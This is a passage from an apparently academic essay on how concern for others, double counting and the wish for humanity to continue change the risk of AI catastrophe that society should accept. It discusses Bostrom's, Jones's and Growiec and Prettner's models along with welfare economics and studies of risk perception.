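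A government ban would also do more than fail to rescue Ann. It would stop a developer who was willing to help her, much as a police officer might stop an ambulance. Stopping a rescuer needs a strong justification, but danger to other people can provide one. An officer may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd even if the patient will die. The justification would be weaker if the ambulance posed only a slight danger, and it would disappear if everyone in the road agreed to let it through.

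A ban could be temporary, since Ann, Ben and Cal could all accept a launch if safety research reduced the risk to 10%. A government that made people like Ann wait might at least owe them the best available medical care in the meantime, but it could not promise that they would live to see the launch.

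## Does counting concern for others count anyone twice?

Hart said that someone who adds up people's wishes, including their wishes for one another, still counts each wish only once. He was right about the wishes, but if several people care about Ann, the total includes her interests several times. A little algebra shows when this changes the acceptable risk.

Let x be a person's self-regarding stake in a launch. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* writes a person's utility as their own stake plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. For Ann, this gives

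u(Ann) = x(Ann) + c(Ann, Ben) × x(Ben) + c(Ann, Cal) × x(Cal).

Here c(Ann, Ben) is the weight of Ann's concern for Ben. At 0 she doesn't care what happens to him, and at 1 she cares as much about his stake as about her own. Ben and Cal have equations of the same form. When the aggregator adds the three equations, Ann's stake appears once in her own utility and again in Ben's and Cal's, in proportion to how much they care about her. Its total weight is

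1 + c(Ben, Ann) + c(Cal, Ann).

Each person's weight in the sum is therefore one plus all the concern that other people direct at them.

Suppose that all three give a weight of 0.5 to each of the others. The aggregator then counts everyone's stake twice, so the combined gain rises from 12 to 24 and the combined loss from 18 to 36. The threshold is 24/60, which is still 40%.

Unequal concern does change the threshold. If Ben and Cal each give Ann's stake a weight of 0.5 and nobody cares about anyone else, her weight is 2, theirs is 1, and the threshold rises to 52.5%. If Ann and Ben care about Cal instead, it falls to 32.5%. Nobody's own prospects differ between the two cases. Dworkin thought this pattern unfair, and it works in reverse for people whom others resent. If Ben gives Cal's stake a weight of −0.5, Cal counts for half a person and the threshold is 46%. Such resentment may be common,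 since *Perfect and total altruism* cites a 2005 finding by Luttmer that people tend to value their neighbours' income negatively.

The weights grow if people care about one another's total utility, which includes the others' own concerns. Suppose Ben gives Ann a weight of 0.5 and Cal gives Ben the same. If these weights apply only to self-regarding stakes, the threshold is about 44%. If Cal instead cares about Ben's total utility, he indirectly gives Ann's stake a weight of 0.25, even though he has no direct concern for her, and the threshold rises to about 46%.

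When concern is mutual, these effects feed back on themselves. If each of the three gives each other person's total utility a weight of 0.25, everyone's stake again ends up with a weight of 2, and the threshold stays at 40%. But if the weight is 0.5, the equations have no solution unless the stakes add up to zero. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied when such systems give people well-defined preferences. They do if the weights each person places on others add up to less than one.

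### Ng's argument against multiple counting

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Ng (1999) gives an example in which unequal concern reverses a decision. A man cares only about his own welfare, while a woman gives his welfare half the weight of her own. Society must choose between two options.

| | His welfare | Her welfare | Her utility, including concern for him | Total welfare | Total utility |
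|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Option Y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Adding up welfare favours X, but adding up utilities favours Y, because the man's welfare then counts 1.5 times. The woman prefers X even after allowing for her concern for him, so counting that concern leads society to choose the option she opposes. Ng argues that total welfare already includes the man's welfare in full, so her concern for it adds nothing that the total lacks. He compares this to laws against parental neglect, which should ensure that children's welfare counts as much as their parents', not more.

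A welfarist could reply that the woman has less to lose than a selfish person in her place. She prefers X by 3 units of utility, whereas on her own welfare alone she would prefer it by 5. The correct figure is 3 if the aggregator is meant to satisfy preferences, and 5 if it is meant to give equal weight to how people's lives go. The charge of double counting is sound only in the second case, so it can't persuade someone who thinks the aggregator should satisfy preferences.

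Ng excludes only some kinds of concern. He distinguishes "minding", where other people's fortunes affect someone's own happiness, from "concerning", where a person would help others even if doing so made them less happy overall. To show that pure concern exists, he imagines that the Devil makes you choose between two buttons. One gives you enormous happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other makes you very slightly less happy and gives everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so neither guilt nor a warm glow can affect your happiness. Most people would still press the second button.

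Ng would leave this pure concern out of the social total but include minding. Suppose one of two similar people must die, and only one has a loving family. Ng thinks most people would hope that the one with the family survives, because the other's death would cause less grief. People other than the victim suffer this grief, so counting it does not count the victim twice. But his rule gives people who are loved an advantage over people who are alone, which Dworkin wanted to avoid.

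Grief has a smaller role in an AI catastrophe that kills everyone at once. Ng's rule would count people's fear beforehand and the happiness they would have continued to take in one another. It would leave out a grandmother's wish, for her grandchildren's own sake, that they live. For the version of Ann who dreads losing her grandchildren, the rule would therefore count only the part of the 8 extra units of loss that affects her own happiness.

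### Caring about survival alone

The threshold stayed at 40% under equal concern because each person weighed the others' gains and losses in the same proportions as the others themselves did. Economists call this non-paternalistic, or pure, altruism. A safety-focused altruist cares about other people's survival but not about the benefits for which those people would accept some danger.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each give a weight of 0.5 to the others' losses in a catastrophe and no weight to the others' gains from success. The combined loss doubles to 36 while the combined gain stays at 12, so the threshold falls to 12/48, or 25%. If they instead give that weight only to the others' gains, the combined gain doubles to 24 while the combined loss stays at 18, so the threshold rises to 24/42, or about 57%.

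| What each person cares about in the others' lives | Ann's threshold | Ben's threshold | Cal's threshold | Threshold of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Gains and losses | 52.5% | 35% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Losses only | 49% | 13% | 7% | 25% |
| Gains only | 91% | 47% | 42% | 57% |

Pure altruism doesn't change the sum, but it brings the three people's risk thresholds closer together. A majority vote would allow a launch at a risk of up to 35%, compared with 20% when they cared only about themselves. If everyone's concern had a weight of 1, all three would agree on a threshold of 40%.

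Safety-focused concern can turn people against a gamble that benefits everyone in expectation. At a 9% risk, Ann, Ben and Cal each have an expected gain on their own stakes. A purely altruistic Cal would be glad of this, but a safety-focused Cal would oppose the launch to protect Ann and Ben from a danger they both want to accept. His concern is paternalistic because he substitutes his own priorities for theirs. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy gives anyone aggregating preferences a reason to be wary of such concern.

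The 25% figure also assumes that people care whether AI kills others but not whether disease does. This is odd, because most of Ann's gain comes from surviving her illness, and someone who cares about her survival should want her to escape the disease as well as the catastrophe. If Ben and Cal give her gain of 9 the same weight as the losses, the combined gain is 21 and the threshold rises to about 37%.

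### The price of a stranger's safety

Governments face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Suppose a safety measure would lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, preventing one death on average. If each person would pay $60 for their own reduction, the total is $6 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. American agencies use such figures to judge regulations, and in 2011 the Transportation Department used about $6 million.

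Many people would also pay to make others safer. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. Respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. If agencies added such sums to the value of a statistical life, many more safety measures would pass a cost-benefit test.

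Bergstrom illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who are fond of each other but keep separate budgets. A larger apartment, with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob, would cost them an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other to be happy, so together they would pay $300. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 and is also sorry about the other's loss.

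The calculation went wrong because it counted Alice's sympathy for Bob's pleasure but not her sympathy for him over the rent he pays. Once both are counted, the apartment is worth taking only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of what each would pay for their own room. Bergstrom had argued for the same conclusion in 1982. If altruism is pure, an analyst asking whether a public project could benefit everyone should add up people's private valuations and ignore what they would pay on one another's behalf.

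This result is about efficiency, meaning whether some way of sharing the cost leaves everyone better off by their own lights. It doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. A utilitarian sum can give a different answer. Suppose Bob loves Alice, with a weight of 0.5, but she doesn't care about him, and he pays all of an extra $240 in rent. If a dollar is worth the same to both, Alice gains 100 and Bob loses 140, so their private stakes add up to −40. Bob's pleasure at Alice's gain adds 50, bringing the total to +10. A utilitarian who counts his love approves of the move, although Bob is 90 worse off even with his love included. Bergstrom's test rejects it because the two rooms together are worth less than $240 to the people who would use them.

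The private test also has limits. Bergstrom shows that a project that passes the test can always be paid for in a way that benefits everyone, but that the test sometimes rejects projects everyone would welcome. For instance, a father might gladly accept a loss to himself because his daughter would gain. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, calls this a "selfish test error". Bergstrom can rule out this error for small changes, under some technical assumptions, if there was no transfer of money that everyone would already have welcomed, but a gamble with everyone's life is not a small change. The test also assumes that gainers can pay losers, which fits an AI launch badly because Ann can't share her recovery.

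Economists have also disagreed about whether the test properly respects what people want. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued that only private valuations belong in the total. W. Michael Hanemann replied that the motive behind a valuation, altruistic or otherwise, makes no difference. Economists estimating the demand for fish, he noted in a passage quoted by Chang, had never excluded Catholics who ate it out of duty. He is right that a purchase made out of duty is as real as any other. But Alice and Bob's calculation went wrong because it counted sympathy for only one side of the bargain, whatever the merits of sympathy as a motive.

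For safety-focused altruists, counting one side is correct, because they care about only one side. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, shows that a utilitarian should take full account of what people would pay for others' safety if, and only if, their altruism is exclusively of this kind. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extends the analysis to mixed cases. Let S be a person's total concern for others' safety, relative to concern for their own, and let W be their total concern for others' wealth, measured the same way. The value of a statistical life should then be multiplied by

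(1 + S) / (1 + W).

Pure altruists have equal S and W, so the multiplier is 1 and their concern cancels out. The usual figures are too low if S is larger and too high if W is larger. When concern is evenly spread, the AI gamble has the same structure, with losses replacing safety and gains replacing wealth. For the safety-focused Ann, Ben and Cal, S is 1 and W is 0, so the combined loss counts double.

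Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, compared people's concern for others' safety with their concern for others' money. He asked 496 Americans to divide ten safety devices between themselves and another person, such as a relative, a co-worker or a foreign stranger. Each device would lower its owner's risk of death over the next decade by 1 in 1,000. They also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away about 28% of the tickets and a considerably larger share of the devices. Long concluded that federal agencies greatly undervalue life.

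*The Value of Human Life* likewise argues that agencies are wrong to overlook safety-focused altruism. But generosity with safety devices doesn't show that altruism should lower the acceptable risk from AI. Long compared safety with money, whereas a successful AI launch might save lives. His respondents might have been just as generous with a cure as with protection from a catastrophe, in which case their concern for others would count both for and against launching. The survey was also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing to share a device.

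### People who have no place in the sum

Bob's sympathy for Alice is redundant because the total already includes Alice's own valuation of the study. This reasoning fails for beneficiaries whose own valuations are not in the total, such as whooping cranes. Bergstrom mentions surveys that ask what people would pay to protect whooping cranes they never expect to see, and he finds it hard to separate private from altruistic values in such cases.

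Future generations are in a similar position. If the total includes only living people's utilities, it leaves out people who might be born in 2150, although a catastrophe would prevent them from ever existing. Counting a living person's concern for them therefore doesn't count them twice, and it may be the only way their interests can affect the result.

Living people's concern can extend to distant generations even if they think only about their own children. Suppose each generation gives half weight to the next generation's total utility. The children's stakes then have a weight of 1/2, the grandchildren's 1/4 and the great-grandchildren's 1/8. If every generation has equally large stakes of its own, all later generations together count for as much as the people alive now.

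Counting living people's concern for future people is still a poor substitute for counting future people directly. Future people would get twice the weight if twice as many living people cared about them, and none if nobody did, even though their own interests would be the same. An aggregator who believes that those interests matter can do better by including them directly, as *The Paradox of Doom* does. Once they are included, the living woman's concern for them becomes redundant in the same way as Bob's, and Ng's objection applies. Ng also complains that people give too little weight to future welfare, which is another reason not to let living people's concern set that weight.

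Someone who holds a person-affecting view would reply that future generations need no representation here, because only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter. If a catastrophe kills everyone, the people who would have been born later never exist, so on this view their absence is a loss to nobody.

The reply answers the claim that the sum is incomplete, but it also defeats the charge of double counting. If possible future people have no interests at stake, a living person who cares about them can't be giving those interests extra weight. Her wish for humanity to continue is then just a preference of hers, like a wish for the cranes to survive. An aggregator may still exclude it because it is external, as Dworkin would, or because it doesn't affect her happiness, as Ng would. A welfarist would count it, whether or not the future people matter in their own right.

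Concern for the future can also favour a launch. Suppose Ann hopes AI will lead to a magnificent later civilisation, and this hope adds 12 to her gain. Ben and Cal fear there will be no descendants, which adds 15 to each of their losses. Their self-regarding stakes are the same as before.

| What the aggregator counts | Total gain | Total loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 | 48 | 33% |
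| Self-regarding stakes only | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Everything except Ann's hope | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Everything except Ben's and Cal's fears | 24 | 18 | 57% |

The same three people can therefore have a combined threshold anywhere from 20% to 57%, depending on the filter. The members of Ann's later civilisation don't exist yet, and many of them never will without a successful launch, so a consistent person-affecting view gives them no more claim to be born than the descendants Ben and Cal worry about. Someone who wants a launch can't consistently dismiss Ben and Cal's fears on the ground that nobody suffers from not being born, yet still count Ann's hope. Someone who opposes the launch because Ann's hope is speculative may have reason to correct the size of her gain, if she has misjudged what AI is likely to achieve, but not to ignore her wish altogether while counting the others' in full.

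Without a further argument for treating hopes and fears differently, the aggregator must choose between 33% and 40%. Harsanyi's 1977 filter gives 33% if the three are personally attached to humanity's future, and 40% if their hopes and fears are impartial moral judgements. At a risk of 35%, whether the launch goes ahead would depend on that distinction.

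## Which way leaving out concern for others moves the acceptable AI risk

Leaving out concern for others can raise the acceptable risk, because it has more effect on people who care about others than on people who don't. When an aggregator leaves out Ann's dread of losing her grandchildren, her acceptable risk goes up from 50% to 90%. One might expect society to become more cautious instead, since people who accept the gamble are gambling with other people's lives. But someone who is reckless with other people's lives usually has no preference about them to leave out.

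The threshold formula shows which way to expect the change. Suppose a person's own stakes are B and D, and concern for others adds G to the gain from success and L to the loss from a catastrophe. The threshold is then

(B + G) / (B + D + G + L).

This is an average of B / (B + D), the threshold for the person's own stakes, and G / (G + L), the threshold for the concern alone, weighted by the size of the stakes in each. Leaving out the concern therefore raises the acceptable risk if the concern's threshold is lower than the threshold for the person's own stakes, and lowers it if the concern's threshold is higher. Ann's dread has a threshold of zero because it gives her no reason to launch.

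The direction thus depends on how much risk self-regarding stakes justify, and published estimates run from less than 1% to 97%.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom reached the highest figure by counting years of life. He assumes that the average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

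(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. In the earlier notation, B is 1,360 years and D is 40.

The 97% is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He calculates the 97% figure by giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. The table varies his assumptions for a choice between launching now and never launching.

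| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with mild risk aversion about length of life | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3%, and life twice as good | 72% |
| Only 20 extra years, all counting equally | 33% |

Discounting at 3% lowers the figure so much because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, but 40 years only to about 18. The second row uses the level of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics. At that level, ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390.

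In his later models, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now, m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which research reduces the danger. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes 5% of the remaining danger each year, people would launch when the risk falls to about 32%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but the average person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a 68% chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss roughly cancel. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait about nine years. With a 3% discount rate, they would wait about 15 years and launch at a risk of 23%.

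Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

### Grandparents and grandchildren

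The calculations so far cover only what happens in each person's own life. Bostrom asks what would change if people's interests included the welfare of those they love. An old woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom concludes that concern for kin "might total up to roughly a wash". He finds it equally unclear whether concern for friends would favour the old or the young.

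This fits the algebra of altruism, in which the combined threshold stays the same if everyone cares equally about one another. For Ann and Cal alone, with Ann as the grandmother, their own stakes add up to a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, so the threshold is 50% with or without equal concern. But if Cal gives Ann's stakes a quarter of the weight of his own, while she gives his half the weight of hers, the threshold falls to about 46%. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on grandchildren caring about their grandparents as much as their grandparents care about them, and he offers no evidence that they do.

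Bostrom identifies another effect if the aggregator gives priority to people who are badly off. This priority favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick have the least time left. But it also gives extra weight to what they care about, including younger people who would do better to wait. Bostrom expects the result to be a slight shift towards a later launch.

Suppose the aggregator doubles the weight of Ann's utility because she is worse off. If only self-regarding stakes count, the threshold for the pair rises from 50% to 63%. If their concern for each other also counts, with a weight of a half in both directions, it rises only to 54%. The difference is large here because Ann's and Cal's stakes are so far apart, but as Bostrom describes, an aggregator who gives priority to the worse off will accept more risk when leaving out concern for others than when counting it.

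### Wanting humanity to continue

Concern for kin may roughly cancel out, because some living people would gain from an early launch and others from a late one. The wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out in this way, since young and old people can share it and the same catastrophe would frustrate it for all of them. Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only concern for people alive today, which leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations. He also suspects, though he gives no survey evidence, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

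A defender of Bostrom's calculation might reply that people who refuse such a bargain are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and it would be an especially risky kind if acting on it led to a launch that killed everyone. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he says would amount to a ban.

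Other critics drew a sharper example from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he notes that x could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then break even, just as a 97% chance of killing everyone does. Most people would call the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble looks even worse to anyone who wants humanity to continue, because the certain killing would leave 240 million of eight billion people, who could rebuild. Bostrom replied online that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to be indifferent between a future with survivors and one without.

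Bostrom agreed in the same discussion that people want the world not to end, but he said this wish belonged in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He also doubted that it influences politics much, since governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations.

The wish would have to be very strong to overturn his undiscounted result. To lower the threshold from 97% to 10%, a person would have to consider the end of humanity as bad as losing another 12,200 years of their own life. With a 3% discount rate, it would be enough to consider it about six times as bad as losing the rest of their own life. Such a concern is much easier to imagine, at least in someone with children.

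Even concern for humanity's survival may give some support to launching superintelligence, which Bostrom argues could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If a successful launch would remove all these dangers, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept an AI risk as high as the chance that humanity will otherwise die out from them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points due to AI. That leaves about 7% for everything else. Forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus leave about 2%. On these estimates, someone who cared only about humanity surviving this century would accept an AI risk of perhaps 2% to 7%. The figure would be higher over a longer period, but close to zero if AI did nothing to reduce the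 other dangers.

### One person standing for everybody

Economists have mostly studied AI risk as a choice between growth and survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. He uses American figures to value a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. When it is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility cannot exceed a ceiling.

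| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives justify far more risk because they add years in which to enjoy what people already have. In Jones's example, halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These added years also explain most of the gap between these figures and Bostrom's 97%.

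In Jones's model, everyone alive at a given time has the same income, prospects and attitude to risk. The number of people cancels out, and so would any concern they had for one another, provided it covered gains and losses alike. Jones therefore doesn't need to say whether they are selfish. But a model with one representative person can't show what happens when a launch would help Ann and hurt Cal, or when Cal has many admirers and Ann has none. Jones does note that people on low incomes would be more willing to gamble than the rich, because they have more to gain from growth.

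A model with one representative person also can't distinguish a shared risk from many separate ones. Jones (2025) remarks in slides from a later talk that a person may die of cancer or be killed by AI, and that only the total risk matters. In the original paper, he admits that his method treats the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction. Many people feel that extinction would be worse, and he thinks that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

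Jones's total includes future people, but it counts their own interests rather than living people's concern for them. Giving future people more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would reject the 91% figure, because it comes from adding up years of life, and for that person more years would not make up for a 91% chance that there will be no more generations.

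A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), comes closer to testing the effect of leaving out concern for others. Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much people should spend to make it safer. In his main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. If people care only about their own lives, they should spend 15.8% of national income each year. If they also have a modest concern for future generations, counting as many future people as there are people alive today, the best level of spending rises to 29.5%, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%.

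Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how well safety spending works. Average spending was 8.1% of national income without concern for future generations and 18.4% with it, so leaving out that concern makes society less cautious in this model. But the setup almost guarantees this result. AI arrives whatever people spend, so concern for future generations can strengthen the case for safety but not the case for launching AI.

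### Fear of a shared ending

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept if AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the answer is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 (the value they consider realistic), and about 0.001% at 2. A planner who accepts a risk would still prefer to remove it. Even at a risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

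The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's table, but much of the difference comes from the value of being alive in each model. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's formulas and results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the acceptable risk in their model would be about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that self-regarding stakes alone would rule out a launch.

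They also suggest that people may fear humanity's extinction more than an equal risk to their own lives, because evolution may have favoured a stronger aversion to shared risks. If each member of a family line faces a separate 10% risk of early death, most survive to have children and the line continues. If all of them face a single 10% risk together in every generation, the line has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. This plausibly explains where the fear comes from, but it doesn't show how strong the fear is today.

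Growiec and Prettner account for the fear of extinction by considering higher discount rates, reasoning that people who expect extinction give less weight to the future. That approach suits a danger that continues for many years better than one that occurs at launch. At a risk aversion of 1.5, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the immediate risk their planner would accept from 0.22% to 0.28%, whereas a greater fear of extinction should reduce the accepted risk. It would be simpler to add the fear to each person's loss in a catastrophe.

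Counting only self-regarding risk tolerance would remove most of that addition, since sharing a risk does not make it more dangerous to each person. An exception is someone whose life's work would lose its point if nobody were left to carry it on, because part of that person's fear is about their own life.

### When a few people decide

Leaving out concern for others can change the decision only if someone is adding up people's preferences. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to launch the AI. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to extinction risk. If so, humanity could act as though it were far less risk-averse than the average person, or even risk-seeking. In their model, lowering the planner's risk aversion from 1.5 to 0.7 makes any risk short of certain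 extinction acceptable.

Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of around 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. In his slides, Jones similarly wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". But the leaders' conduct is poor evidence of what risk they think is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner also say that leaders may feel forced to gamble by their competitors. A chief executive who expects a rival to launch at a risk of 25% might launch at 20%, while believing that nobody should launch at more than 5%.

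Asking such leaders to consider only their own stakes might make matters worse. The founder who wants to be remembered for building superintelligence would still accept a 70% risk, because fame counts as a personal good under Dworkin's filter. Another founder, held back mainly by fear for his children, would accept more risk than before. The filter would restrain a leader who was taking the risk to defeat a rival country. But if the stakes of all eight billion people were added up, these motives would have little effect on the total, with or without the filter.

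### When the filter lowers the acceptable risk

Leaving out concern for others lowers the acceptable risk when that concern is mostly a reason to launch. Examples include Ben's fondness for Ann, his hatred of a neighbouring nation, parents' hope that AI will cure a sick child, and people's wish for democracies to build powerful AI before dictatorships do.

The effect of the wish for humanity to survive is harder to classify because it depends on how much risk people's own stakes already justify. The table is based on three assumptions: everyone has this wish, it matters to them as much as their own stakes, and it justifies a risk of 7%, the higher of the two estimates for this century.

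| Source of the self-regarding figure | Own stakes only | With the wish for humanity to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 52% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 44% | 26% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, mortality halved | 29% | 18% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with Jones's value of life | 16% | 11% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, growth only | 4.9% | 6% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | 3.6% |

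Counting only self-regarding risk tolerance raises the acceptable risk in the first four rows, by 45 percentage points in the first. It lowers the acceptable risk in the last two, because people who would hardly risk their lives for more consumption might risk a little more to protect humanity from other dangers. That depends on AI removing those dangers, but Growiec and Prettner think it could just as well increase them, for instance by designing deadly pathogens. If AI had no effect on them, the wish for humanity's survival would justify no risk, and leaving that wish out would raise the acceptable risk in every row.

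The people who most want an early launch usually appeal to cures and longer lives, the benefits that produce the high figures in the upper rows. If they are right about what AI can do, a society that ignored its members' wish for humanity to survive would accept considerably more risk than one that counted it.

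## Can self-regarding risk tolerance be measured separately?

Bostrom, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner calculated acceptable risks from assumptions about lifespans, incomes and the value of a year of life. Anyone who wants to add up real people's self-regarding tolerances needs to know the highest chance of catastrophe each person would accept if nobody else's life depended on the result. Nobody faces AI risk in that form, so the answer has to come from people's other behaviour or from asking them. A vote won't reveal it because, as Dworkin observed, votes mix personal and external preferences.

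### Reading tolerance from behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. He then compared voluntary activities such as skiing, hunting and smoking, where people judge the danger for themselves, with involuntary ones such as living with electric power, where an authority decides. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk when they had chosen it.

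The voluntary figures don't isolate self-regarding tolerance, and the thousandfold gap doesn't measure how much more careful people are with other people's lives. Skiers enjoy skiing, so their accidents are poor evidence of how much risk other people would accept. A skier with young children may take the easier slope for their sake, so voluntary choices can reflect concern for others. The gap also reflects how much control people have over a risk. A man who cares about nobody else may still resent a power station that a company builds next to his house.

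Later critics attacked Starr's starting assumption, arguing that people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't escape it. When psychologists asked Americans directly in the 1970s, respondents thought many existing risks were too high. Their judgements depended on how much they dreaded a hazard and how uncertain it seemed. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted whether researchers could identify any "socially acceptable" threshold.

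Starr's later distinction between individual and societal risk doesn't solve the problem either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that individual risk now means one person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk means the chance of an event that kills many people. Both terms describe the danger, not the motives of those who accept or refuse it. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A citizen could support that limit out of fear for herself or for her neighbours.

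Khlaaf and Myers West add that governments and regulators have not agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, so developers have set their own. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should calculate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Many specialists seem to agree, since respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, generally favoured having several groups set the thresholds. But an agreed process for choosing a limit could either count people's concern for others or leave it out.

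### Paying for private and public safety

Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay for a measure that protects only them, and what they would pay for one that protects everybody. The difference between the two amounts might be read as the value people place on protecting others. In the Greensboro survey, the amount for protecting everybody was about five times the amount for protecting only oneself.

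Other studies have found the opposite difference. The economists Magnus Johannesson, Per-Olov Johansson and Richard O'Conor reported in 1996 that Swedes would pay more for a safety device in their own car than for a public road programme that reduced their risk by the same amount. Subtracting the private amount from the public one gives a negative number here, which is implausible as a measure of altruism because it would mean that these drivers wanted one another to be harmed.

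Other explanations are more likely. A driver can fit a device and see that it works, but may doubt that the government will spend a road safety tax well. Some people dislike taxes, and others expect their neighbours to pay. A pure altruist also considers what a tax costs everyone else, as Alice should have considered Bob's share of the rent. The difference between private and public values therefore reflects both concern for others and views about who provides the safety and who pays for it. Such views would matter a great deal for AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

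Public spending is just as hard to interpret. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer asks whether officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and neglect cars, diet and smoking. Voters could demand the same spending either because they misjudge the odds or because they know the odds but care about whole communities being destroyed. Harsanyi's true-preferences test would correct the misjudged odds, while Dworkin would leave out the concern for communities.

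### Choosing risks for somebody else

Psychologists have compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take on someone else's behalf. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 such studies, with a total of 7,576 participants. In the choices for others, the recipient had no say and had to accept the result. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

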